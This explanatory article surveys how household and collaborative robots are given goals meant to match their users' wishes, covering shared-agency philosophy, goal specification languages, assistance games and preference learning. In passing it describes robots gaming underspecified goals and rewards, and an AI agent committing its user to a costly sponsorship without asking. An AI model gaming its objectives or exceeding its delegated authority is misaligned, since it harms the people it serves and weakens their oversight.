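# Robots designed to share their users' goals, and how far those goals match what users want

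## What does it mean for a robot to share a goal with its user?

Robots now work close to people, in homes as cleaners, companions and helpers, and in workplaces as collaborative robots or "cobots" (definitions vary) that operate without a safety cage. Each has a designed goal, which its makers or installers chose and built into it. Makers and researchers often call this a shared goal. For example, a family and its robot both work towards a calm household, or a worker and a robot both work towards a finished assembly. "Shared goal" has several meanings, and a robot can satisfy one while failing another.

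A bedtime reminder is a simple example of a shared goal. For *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) planned reminders with ten families, then left a mobile robot in eight of the homes for about four days. A typical request was "Remind Charlie to go to bed at 10 pm." The robot drove to a set place and took a photograph. If the picture showed people or relevant objects, the system sent it to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, to check whether it was the right moment for the reminder. One evening the robot told a boy it was time for bed, and he told it to shut up.

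A goal is the representation of a desired state. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016), a robotics paper, takes this definition from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Here the desired state is a child in bed at about ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", and a child may well prefer another half hour of play to sleep. The users of a household robot are all the people who live with it and deal with it, whether or not they bought it, so they include both the mother who asked for the reminder and the boy who received it. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Xu and colleagues cite family research that links steady routines to children's wellbeing and to less conflict at home, so the reminder could be good for the boy even if he would prefer to keep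 playing.

### Matching, serving and joint commitment

In the weakest sense, a robot shares a person's goal when its target matches the person's. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) define this precisely in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*. They call what a designer or user wants from the robot a "purpose", and the robot's internal representation of it a "desire". The two are aligned if, in each setting, they correspond to the same concrete state. "Fruit sorted into containers" might mean bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another, and an aligned robot would reach the right state in both.

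Having a goal that matches the user's is a weak requirement, which even a kitchen timer set for ten o'clock meets. The philosopher John Searle described people scattered about a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains that these people have the same destination but are not doing anything together, whereas dancers who make identical movements as part of a performance are.

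A robot does more than match a fixed target when it serves whatever aim the person turns out to have. Suppose cousins are visiting and the mother decides that Charlie can stay up. A robot that only matches last week's target will still announce bedtime, while one that serves her aim will drop the reminder. Engineers model this with assistance games, in which a robot serves a person's reward function (a rule that scores outcomes with numbers) without knowing at first what it is. Baldassarre and colleagues separate a "need", which a designer hardwires, from a "mission", which the robot learns from its user. They add that learning a mission also requires some criterion that the designer hardwires, such as one that drives the robot to interact with the user to find out the purpose.

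Service is one-way, since the person has no obligation to cooperate with the robot. The most demanding sense is joint commitment, in which both sides commit to an activity and adjust to each other as it goes on. This is what people usually mean by teamwork, and what phrases such as "robot teammate" suggest.

### Bratman's conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of joint commitment in 1992, calling it "shared cooperative activity". *Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2004) illustrates the three features he named with two people carrying a table through a doorway. Mutual responsiveness keeps their movements coordinated. Commitment to the joint activity assures each person that the other will not drop an end halfway. Commitment to mutual support means each will help if the other struggles.

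A structure of intentions underlies these features. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) sets it out in five building blocks, using the example of two people travelling to Boston together. The right-hand column below applies these building blocks to household robots.

| Building block | The trip to Boston | A present household robot |
|---|---|---|
| An intention that "we" act | Each intends that the two of them travel | Has a target state and a plan, with nothing that clearly amounts to a "we" |
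| Interlocking intentions | Each intends the trip to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the car trunk | Can estimate a person's intention; the bedtime robot checked mainly who was present and what they were doing |
| Meshing subplans and mutual responsiveness | Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and adjusts to the other | Can do much of this in a narrow task |
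| Interdependent persistence | Each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal | Continues on a schedule or until it reaches the target state, unless engineers make it track the person's commitment |
| Openness | Each is in a position to know all this about the other | Can announce its plans and status, but may fail to |

Engineers have been able to build the third of these for more than twenty years, at least for small tasks. Hoffman and Breazeal programmed a humanoid robot to work through a set of buttons with a human partner. It divided the task, considered its partner's actions before choosing its own, and asked for help with a step it could not perform. Their design also distinguished "state-change" goals, which the robot keeps attempting until the world is in the required state, from "just-do-it" goals, for which it acts once and stops. A bedtime robot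 with a state-change goal would persist until the child was in bed, while one with a just-do-it goal would stop once it had spoken.

Meshing subplans matter because people can agree on an end but disagree about the means. If one person plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple, they do not share an intention to paint it. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked a software agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) makes the general point that people and AI may agree on the goal and the present state of the task but still differ over what the AI should do next.

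Yao concludes that present systems mimic responsiveness, interlocking subplans and persistence, but form no we-intentions, hold no real commitments and take no part in common knowledge. That seems to describe the bedtime robot accurately. It does not quite settle whether such a robot can act jointly with anyone. Yao treats the conditions as necessary, while Bratman now offers his building blocks as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. Bratman's core cases also leave out authority. Bratman (2008) has in mind something like a duet without a conductor, whereas a family that owns a robot can give it orders and switch it off.

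Philosophers also disagree about whether sharing a goal requires obligations. Margaret Gilbert argues that acting together rests on a joint commitment, under which each party owes it to the other to do its part. If she is right, a machine that cannot have obligations cannot share a goal in this sense, however well it coordinates. Bratman replies with the example of a string quartet whose members insist they have no obligations to one another but still play together. On his view, the difficulty for a robot lies in its intentions, not its lack of obligations.

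Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, ask a more practical question: what does a commitment do for the people involved? It reduces their uncertainty about whether the partner is motivated, how the two will proceed, and whether both know that they agree. It also entitles them to complain. Rackham, a guide robot that worked in a space museum from 2002 to 2005, recorded that it had taken on the task, that the visitor knew this, and that the visitor had agreed to come along. It used these records mostly when setting up a tour and hardly at all once the tour was under way. Fernandez Castro and colleagues propose a robot that would monitor whether the visitor is following, stop and look back if not, and apologise and change speed if the fault is its own. They had not yet implemented it.

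According to *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), people probably cannot experience an AI as a teammate unless they perceive it as pursuing goals and making decisions. Yao warns that users who mistake the imitation for the real thing delegate more and check less. Making a robot feel more like a partner may therefore weaken the oversight it requires because of its shortcomings.

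### The basic compact

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, draw on cockpits, traffic and army exercises and list four requirements for joint activity. The participants must agree to work together, be predictable to one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. They call this agreement the "basic compact". It is often tacit, needs constant renewal, and typically requires somebody to relax a short-term goal of their own for the sake of a longer-term one. It also requires a party that is dropping out to let the others know, as a driver rushing someone to hospital does by turning on the emergency lights.

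Klein and colleagues judged that no automation that existed then or was expected soon could enter fully into such a compact. They could imagine a limited version in which the machine was a kind of novice that took things literally and missed nuance. Language models have since made part of that judgement out of date. The mother of the boy who argued about bedtime recalled the robot answering with something like sympathy for not wanting to go to bed yet.

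Robots have been worse at meeting the duty to signal. Xu and colleagues found that their robot often failed to navigate and alerted no one, and in four homes the battery ran out unnoticed after the robot missed its charging dock. Making the robot ask for help aloud would not have required any advance in AI.

Control is also unequal. Parents could set the schedule and put the robot into privacy mode, but the robot could not make a child who ignored it comply. One child said the robot was not motivating because it "won't hit me", unless it told the parents. Children took part in the planning sessions, but this did not amount to agreeing to a bedtime, and the boy who answered back gave up none of his own short-term goals. The robot had the same target as his mother and served her aim, but it had no agreement with the boy.

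### Where the preference gap opens

The preference gap is the difference between a robot's designed goal and what its users want. It can differ between people in the same home. The remedy depends on where the gap arises.

A robot's makers may give it a goal that its users do not share. A company might build a bedtime robot for strict punctuality when the family cares more about a peaceful evening. Better cameras would not fix this, because they would only help the robot pursue the wrong goal more accurately. The boy had this kind of mismatch with his robot, which had read the situation correctly but was built to promote something he did not want.

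Even when users do hold the goal a robot is meant to share, it may be badly translated into the robot. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, point out that people convey their goals twice, to engineers during design and to the robot during operation, and that much goes unsaid both times. Someone asked to fetch an object from a room with a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told, but a robot needs that constraint spelled out. One family in the reminder study wanted phones put away at meals, and the plan tied the reminder to the place where they normally ate. When they moved dinner to the patio for several nights, the robot could not easily deliver the reminder. Even a clear written goal may not be enough. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) observes that the parties can read it differently and that it can go out of date.

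Lastly, the robot may have a sound aim, properly encoded, but misread the person or the scene. Xu and colleagues' robot gave a screen-time warning to a boy who was reading a book with a friend. It gave a girl a reminder meant for her mother. Because a door was closed, it overestimated the mess in a playroom and sent a girl to tidy it when it was already fairly tidy. The families were mostly forgiving, and the boy with the book found the mistake funny. These errors are the easiest to notice, so they may get disproportionate attention.

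### Evidence about what users want

To measure a preference gap, researchers need to know what users want, and each kind of evidence can mislead them.

Stated preferences are what people say they want in surveys and interviews. The answers depend on the options the researcher offers. Families in the reminder study mostly chose routines for children, but 16 of the 20 cards they were shown described children's activities, and the cards came from an earlier ranking by parents.

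In an experiment, researchers can let people choose between robots, or between ways for a robot to behave, and record what they pick. This is better than asking them in one respect, because they have to act. But they may choose something because it is new. Several of the families said four days was too short to judge the robot's effect, partly because its appeal might wear off.

Continued use of a robot may be a revealed preference, a sign that people value it, but usage also drops for unrelated reasons. In one study, a family received only two reminders because its robot failed to dock and lost power, while another family received 25. A researcher who saw only those counts might wrongly conclude that the first family had lost interest.

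Judgement on reflection is what people think after they have had an experience and time to consider it. The boy who told the robot to shut up later said that he would not have sought out some of the reminders, but that the ones forced on him were still helpful. This could be his considered view, and a better guide to what he wants than his temper at bedtime. But children did the exit interviews with at least one parent, so he had reason to give an answer that a parent would like.

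## How do engineers write a shared goal into a robot?

Engineers write goals into robots in four main forms: a logical condition on the state of the room, a reward function, a rule that links a trigger to an action, and a plain-language instruction to a model that controls the robot. Many robots combine them.

Suppose an owner wants a robot to tidy the living room. Four toys and a blanket lie on the floor, and two half-full mugs stand on the coffee table. One of the toys is a block castle that a child spent the afternoon building.

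### A condition on the state of the room

A logical condition describes how the room should be when the robot has finished, and leaves open how the robot gets there. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, introduced a language for such conditions, the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL). BEHAVIOR itself is a benchmark, a set of simulated household chores on which researchers test robot software. A BDDL goal consists of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of one or two objects, joined by words such as "and", "not" and "forall". With simplified object names, the living-room goal could look like this:

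```
(:goal
  (and
    (forall (?toy - toy)
      (inside ?toy toy_box_1))
    (forall (?mug - mug)
      (not (ontop ?mug coffee_table_1)))
    (ontop blanket_1 sofa_1)))
```

An engineer can write the goal of a tidy room as a list of conditions: every toy must be in the box, no mug may be on the coffee table, and the blanket must be on the sofa. A robot can meet all three and still leave the room in a state its owner would not call tidy, if it puts a toy castle in the box in pieces, stands the mugs on the carpet and drops the blanket on the sofa in a heap.

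The condition does have real strengths. It accepts any arrangement that passes the tests, and it works in another living room without rewriting. It also allows partial credit. The software expands the goal into separate facts and calculates what fraction of them are true. If there are several ways to satisfy the goal, it takes the one closest to completion:

```
Q = max over options of (true facts in the option / all facts in the option)
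```

The living-room goal expands into seven facts, so a robot that boxed three toys and moved the blanket would score 4/7, or about 57%, on Q. A robot that knocked over a lamp could still score 100%, because Srivastava and colleagues measure disruption to the rest of the room separately, as "disarrangement".

Someone also has to decide what each chore means. Srivastava and colleagues paid freelancers with no training in logic to define each activity as they understood it, and collected two definitions per activity because people understand chores differently. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the benchmark to 1,000 activities, most of them from a survey of what people want robots to do, but collected only one definition for each. Five experienced data annotators rated the reasonableness of these definitions at 4.975 out of 5 on average. A household might still want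 something different from what a definition requires. The goal in BEHAVIOR's *cleaning bedroom 0* requires the trousers to be in cabinets and the dust to be gone, but it also requires a painting on top of the bed and a vacuum cleaner next to it.

Predicates need thresholds too. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a window counts as open once it has moved more than 5% of its range. Li and colleagues noticed that under the older definitions a robot could complete an activity by opening a window a crack. They paired "open" with "closed", so that where a definition says "not open", the window has to be properly shut. They also left out activities that involve other people or live animals, or that need very precise arrangements, such as setting up a nativity scene.

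A condition on the end state also leaves out what the robot does along the way. *TaskGround* (2026) adds checks on the robot's path for tasks where the process matters. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) proposes specifying robot tasks in temporal logic, which has terms such as "always" and "until". Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, point out that an end state can itself include facts about the past, such as whether the robot ever entered a forbidden room. Logic can therefore express these constraints, but someone has to think of them first.

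### A reward with weights

A reward function can express how much each thing matters. The invented weights below add points for tidying and subtract them for damage and time.

| Term | Points | Careful run, 30 minutes | Hurried run, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each toy in the box | +10 | 40 | 40 |
| Each unbroken mug in the kitchen | +5 | 10 | 5 |
| Blanket on the sofa | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each broken object | −10 | 0 | −10 |
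| Each minute | −1 | −30 | −10 |
| Total | | 25 | 30 |

A robot that maximises this total will hurry. The owner comes home to a clear floor, a blanket on the sofa and a broken mug, and the robot's scoring rates this as the better result.

Doubling the penalty for breakage to 20 would bring the hurried run down to 20 points, so the careful run would score higher. But a very large penalty could stop the robot from tidying at all. Suppose the penalty is 100, and even a careful robot has a 30% chance of breaking a mug. Its expected total is 25 − 0.3 × 105, or −6.5, so it would do better to stay on its charger and score zero. The weights have to settle every trade-off the robot might face, and few owners have thought about how much extra time they would accept to avoid a broken mug.

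A reward that matches the goal can also be hard for a robot to learn from. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to store decorations in a cabinet and rewarded them only when a decoration was inside, not for opening the drawer first. Robots that learned using basic motor commands scored zero on this and two other activities. Robots with ready-made skills such as picking and pushing reached average Q scores of 0.49 to 0.88. Engineers can add rewards for intermediate steps, but then a robot may collect points for opening drawers without putting anything away.

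Engineers can also leave the weights unknown at the start. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) defines the robot's objective as the user's net value, or benefits minus costs. The robot can't observe this value directly, so it must estimate it from the user.

### A rule with a trigger

An engineer, or the owner, could instead write a rule such as "If it is 7 pm and there are toys on the living-room floor, put each of them in the box." The family reminder robot worked similarly, with a set time and place for each reminder. The owner can read such a rule, predict what the robot will do, and change the rule without retraining anything.

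But a rule specifies what the robot does rather than how the room ends up. If a child tips out the box at ten past seven, the toys stay on the floor even though the robot has followed its rule. The rule would also send the robot in during a birthday party. The owner can add exceptions, but only for situations that somebody foresaw. Fixed rules suit behaviour that should rarely vary, and Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of a reflex for avoiding obstacles.

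### A plain-language instruction

The owner could also say "tidy the living room" to a robot that uses a vision-language-action model, which resembles a vision-language model but produces movements instead of text. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes the model's inputs as camera images, a language instruction and the position of the robot's joints. The model uses these to predict a short sequence of actions. This design doesn't give the owner a description of the finished room to check beforehand.

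Language can express almost any goal, including "do it quietly" and "leave the castle alone", but words like "tidy" are vague. A robot told to tidy a room might put the owner's reading glasses in a drawer and a half-read newspaper in the recycling. Most people would call the room tidy, but the owner would have to search for the glasses.

Benchmark designers avoid much of this vagueness by deciding in advance what the words mean. BEHAVIOR's *Task 18*, "Tidying Bedroom", instructs the robot to move the book from the bed to either nightstand and to place two sandals side by side next to the bed. The formal version, *tidying bedroom 0*, lists the same book and sandals. The software grades the robot with BDDL predicates, so the robot succeeds when the room matches the designers' idea of a tidy bedroom.

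Even with instructions this explicit, robots have done poorly at the chores. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning entry in that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, which averaged 26% across 50 simulated tasks and included correction rules specific to the challenge. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single learned policy for the 100 tasks in the 2026 edition. A score of 26% mostly reflects what the robot failed to do, and gives little evidence of whether an owner would have liked the result.

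### What people leave unsaid

The robot that broke up the castle violated no stated rule, but a friend helping to tidy would have left the castle alone or asked. Leahy and Siu distinguish three ways in which people convey tasks: symbolic instructions, demonstrations, and expectations that both sides already share. Robots differ most from people in these shared expectations. Someone asked to bring milk will look in the refrigerator, or for a kitchen if there is no refrigerator nearby. To do the same, a robot needs some encoding of how milk, refrigerators and kitchens are related.

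Leahy and Siu collected common expectations from psychology, law and the study of language. People expect others to move efficiently, to look at the thing they are about to handle, and to adjust when conditions change. Leahy and Siu also include the legal principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed, though they note that it may not hold outside Western societies. A planner treats a BDDL goal in much the same way, allowing any action the goal doesn't rule out, which is a poor rule for a robot in someone's home.

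Asking people for their expectations only partly helps, because experts stop noticing the steps they perform automatically. Leahy and Siu recommend interviews in which a person breaks the task into three to six steps, explains the decisions involved and talks through a difficult case. They also recommend that engineers watch the person at work. The engineers then fill in a matrix with expectations along one side and parts of the robot along the other. If users expect a tidying robot to leave unfinished projects alone, engineers would check whether the camera can recognise such a project, whether the planner can work around it and whether the interface lets the robot ask the user about it. When engineers cannot meet an expectation, Leahy and Siu say they should warn users and explain why. The proposal seems sensible, but Leahy and Siu left testing it to future work.

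### Goal state divergence

Sikes and colleagues offer a way to measure what a goal leaves out. They treat a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Goal state divergence is the set of facts that hold in the end state the person expects or in the one the robot reaches, but not in both:

```
GSD(πᴴ, Mᴴ, πᴿ, Mᴿ) = Tᴴ(Iᴴ, πᴴ) Δ Tᴿ(Iᴿ, πᴿ)
```

H stands for the human and R for the robot. M is a model of the task, including what the robot can do, I is the starting state in that model, and π is a plan. T gives the plan's end state, and Δ gives the facts that appear in only one of the two end states. If the owner expects both mugs in the kitchen and the robot leaves them on the carpet, the divergence contains four facts: two mugs missing from the kitchen and two present on the carpet. Both end states satisfy the BDDL goal above.

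In the main example, a person asks a robot to water greenhouse plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering pail, not knowing that it can use a hose. Using the hose is the most efficient plan, so the robot sprays the lamps along with the plants. It has watered the plants as asked, but the lamps shatter and the sparks start a fire.

Sikes and colleagues would change the greenhouse and leave the instruction as it is. A designer could put the pail closer to the robot, move the hose out of reach, or fit covers to the lamps. Since nobody knows which plan the person has in mind, their method calculates the smallest and largest possible divergence across all plans. It then searches for the cheapest set of changes that brings both numbers below chosen limits. The largest divergence accounts for even absurdly roundabout plans. Removing the hose reduces it, but moving the hose to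 the far end of the greenhouse does not, because the robot could still fetch it.

The evidence so far concerns computing time and comes from tests without human participants. Sikes and colleagues took standard planning problems, deleted five random facts from a simulated person's picture of the starting state, and timed the search for a fix. On one set of block-stacking problems, their method took about 74 seconds, compared with 387 seconds for trying the possible changes one by one. The method also needs a model of what the person believes, which would be hard to obtain for a whole family. It counts every fact equally, so a mug on the carpet adds as much as a plant on fire.

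Rearranging the environment also inconveniences users. The gardener may want the hose. In the living room, the family could put the castle on a high shelf every evening before the robot starts, but they would then be doing some of its tidying.

### The purpose framework

All these methods require someone to specify the task in advance. Open-ended learning robots instead explore on their own and build up skills for later use, guided by signals such as novelty, surprise or improvement at a task. Left to themselves, they may spend time on things nobody needs, look inside a personal bag or break something fragile. The purpose framework of Baldassarre and colleagues is meant to steer this exploration towards what users want.

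The user's purpose gives different outcomes a utility, which is a number for how desirable each one is. For the living room, the purpose might be a clear floor and belongings that are easy to find. The robot's internal version of this purpose is called its desire. If the robot learns its desire from the user, the desire gives outcomes the same utilities. The robot then works out concrete goals for each setting, such as putting toys in the toy box at home or in a suitcase on holiday.

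The mapping can fail at each step. If every tidy room in the robot's training examples had its contents in containers, the robot may form the desire "everything in a container" without learning that people need to find things again, and put the glasses in the toy box. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the alignment problem. A robot with the right desire can still attach it to the wrong objects, for instance by mistaking the dog's basket for the toy box, which is a failure of grounding. Plain language does not remove this risk, since a user and a robot can connect the same sentence to different things.

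A robot may also have competing desires, such as a need to charge its battery or a built-in drive to explore, that could interrupt the tidying. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest ranking desires strictly, for example with safety above cleaning, or letting their priorities shift with the circumstances.

The framework is theoretical, but an imagined case shows how a user might correct a robot over time. The user wants the robot to visit people during the day and gives each daytime visit a utility of +1. The robot also visits at night, because nothing discourages it. The user then adds a utility of −10 for night visits and +1 for recharging at night, hoping that a full battery will leave the days free for visits. A robot that visits and recharges in the same night now gets −10 + 1 = −9. Recharging during the day still carries no penalty, so the user may have to forbid that as well.

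## How can a robot learn its user's goal?

A robot can treat its user's behaviour as evidence about a goal that nobody has written down. Users who would struggle to choose the weights in a reward function still give clues to those weights when they carry mugs to the kitchen one at a time or push the robot's arm away from a block castle.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the assistance game as a game between a person and a robot in which both earn exactly the same reward. It has these parts:

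| Part | Meaning | In the living room |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every way the world can be | Where the toys, mugs and blanket are |
| Actions | What each player can do | The robot lifts a block; the owner points at it |
| Transitions | How likely each next state is, given both actions | A gripped mug may slip |
| Reward, with parameters θ | What each outcome is worth; only the person knows θ | How much the castle matters |
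| Starting probabilities | How likely each first state and each θ is; both players know these | Most owners want toys in the box |
| Discount | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | Tidy now or tidy tonight |

In each round, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot always aims to maximise the person's total reward, and only its estimate of θ changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress this point because a robot that copied a person's reward function would learn, after watching someone get coffee in the morning, to get coffee for itself.

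Uncertainty about θ gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants the castle's blocks in the box, which would be worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that the owner wants the castle kept, in which case breaking it costs 50. A question costs 1 point for the interruption. With these invented numbers, the expected scores are:

```
Box the blocks now:  0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8
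Leave the castle:    0
Ask first:           0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6
```

Watching and waiting can be worthwhile for the same reason. If the child comes back to the castle a few minutes later, the robot gets its answer after only a short delay. But the incentive disappears as the robot becomes more confident. Once its estimate passes 98%, boxing the blocks without asking scores higher, so a robot that is confident and wrong will break the castle.

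The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ, so if θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples scores 1.02, but the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each scores only 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better overall by choosing the action that scores slightly less at first. A robot that assumes every action is an efficient attempt at the task can misread a person who is teaching it.

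The definition assumes that there is only one person, who knows θ, and that θ never changes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people whose wishes may conflict. The best pair of strategies also requires the two players to coordinate in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

### A game with more goals

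For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. In the game, an AI assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself made it slightly more active, but it then no longer had the same goal as the person. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

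The AssistanceZero algorithm uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to compare possible moves. When working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

Sixteen people then tried AssistanceZero. Each built the same house five times, the first time for practice. The other four times, in random order, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks,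 AssistanceZero would remove others like them.

The researchers gave each player a transparent blueprint of the house, so players didn't have to decide what to build. Households have no such blueprint for a tidy living room, and an assistant that can infer a fixed, detailed plan may do less well when the plan is vague or changing.

### Inferring a goal from a movement

A robot can use Bayes' rule to turn an action into evidence about a goal:

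```
P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)
```

P(goal) is the robot's estimate before it sees the action. The robot also needs P(action | goal), the chance that a person with that goal would act this way. Researchers commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose low-cost actions but sometimes choose worse ones:

```
P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost(action, goal))
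                   / sum over all actions of exp(−β × cost)
```

The number β sets how reliably people choose the cheapest action. At zero they act at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. P(action) is the same for every goal. If the sum over actions is also the same for every goal, as in the symmetrical example below, both drop out of the comparison:

```
P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−β × cost(action, goal))
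```

Suppose a red cup stands to the left of a person's hand and a blue cup the same distance to the right. The person usually drinks from the blue cup, so the robot starts with 70% for blue and 30% for red. The hand then moves a little to the left. This costs nothing for someone reaching for the red cup, but is a detour of 4 centimetres for someone reaching for the blue one. With β at 0.5 per centimetre:

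```
Red:   0.30 × exp(−0.5 × 0) = 0.300
Blue:  0.70 × exp(−0.5 × 4) = 0.095
P(red | left) = 0.300 / (0.300 + 0.095) = 0.76
```

A second movement with the same costs raises the estimate for red to 96%. A movement straight ahead, which costs the same for either cup, would leave it at 30%. The choice of β matters a great deal:

| β | Estimate for red after one movement left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 39% |
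| 0.5 | 76% |
| 2 | 99.9% |

A robot with a high β helps sooner, but it may also fetch the wrong cup after one stray movement.

Real people fit the formula only loosely. Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated players to maximise reward, including one that approximated noisy rationality. That player finished 96% of a house within five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these reward-maximising players performed worst. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of recorded human play, although the recordings came from only five people.

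The cup calculation also treats the person as if they were acting alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how this can leave the person unable to get what they want. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each place one more. One design needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot starts with a 20% estimate that the person wants the first design. The person does want it, and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other design would do the same half the time, so the robot's estimate rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. It puts its own block on top and completes the wrong design. The result would also have been wrong if the person had put a block on top. Whenever the starting estimate is below a third, the person has no move that prevents the mistake,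 however rational the robot assumes them to be.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the move as a message. Someone who wanted the second design could have signalled it by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first. The robot then finds the right design after one move. Their proof covers tasks in which the person can signal clearly without doing worse at the task, and they tested the method by calculation, without human participants. Other researchers have objected that such robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about whether a person is trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control.

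### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and language

A demonstration gives the robot a whole example to learn from. For *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. They were to keep the cup away from a laptop. The robot scored paths using three features, which are measurable aspects of the task:

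```
cost = θ₁ × effort + θ₂ × distance from table + θ₃ × closeness to laptop
```

The robot then used Bayes' rule to find weights that made the person's path score well compared with 1,500 alternatives. Ten of the 12 demonstrations clearly indicated that the laptop mattered. Keeping the cup near the table was harder to teach because most people lowered the cup gradually, while the best path under the formula drops to the tabletop at once. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations together to identify the right weight.

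Demonstrating a task can also be hard for some of the people a household robot could help most. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026) point out in *PARAssist* that older adults with limited mobility may struggle to perform the task themselves.

Comparisons are easier to give. The person sees two paths, A and B, and picks one. The noisily rational model gives the chance of each choice:

```
P(choose A) = exp(−β × cost(A)) / (exp(−β × cost(A)) + exp(−β × cost(B)))
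```

If someone repeatedly picks the slower path that stays away from the laptop, the robot gives more weight to avoiding the laptop. But it learns little from each choice, and it doesn't learn the reason for the preference. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, object that learning from comparisons takes a lot of data from many people, so it tends to capture what they have in common and miss what one person wants.

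With a physical correction, the person pushes the robot while it works. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, measures how the features change, and adjusts the weights:

```
new θ = old θ − α × (features of bent path − features of planned path)
```

α sets the size of each adjustment. If a downward push reduces the distance from the table by 5 and α is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.5. The robot plans a new path with the updated weights and continues, usually closer to the table. The person only has to correct what they dislike, but the robot must work out which feature they meant to change.

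Language can convey preferences that are awkward to demonstrate, but instructions are often as vague as "tidy the living room". A robot could choose which type of help to ask for. In *REALM*, Hagenow and Shah (2025) estimate how much the robot's uncertainty would fall if a person took remote control, corrected it or chose among a few options, and weigh this against the effort each requires. In their user study, people could complete tasks while giving the robot little feedback.

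### From TidyBot to today's household systems

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) showed that a robot could use a language model to generalise from a handful of examples. They gave the model typed placements: yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarised these as "light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet" and applied this rule to new clothes. An image classifier then needed to recognise only the categories in the rule.

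Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios in four types of room. It chose the right place for 91.2% of objects that were not among the examples. The physical robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. An owner can read the rule and correct it, which is harder with a list of numerical weights. But many rules can fit the same few examples. The owner of those shirts might be separating summer clothes from winter ones, and would find out that the robot had learned a different rule only when it put a white winter jumper in the drawer.

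A robot also needs to know more than where things go. *EgoAsk*, a 2026 paper on teaching robots about personal belongings, includes ownership, emotional value, special uses and daily routines. A rule about putting toys in boxes doesn't account for a child having spent an afternoon on the castle.

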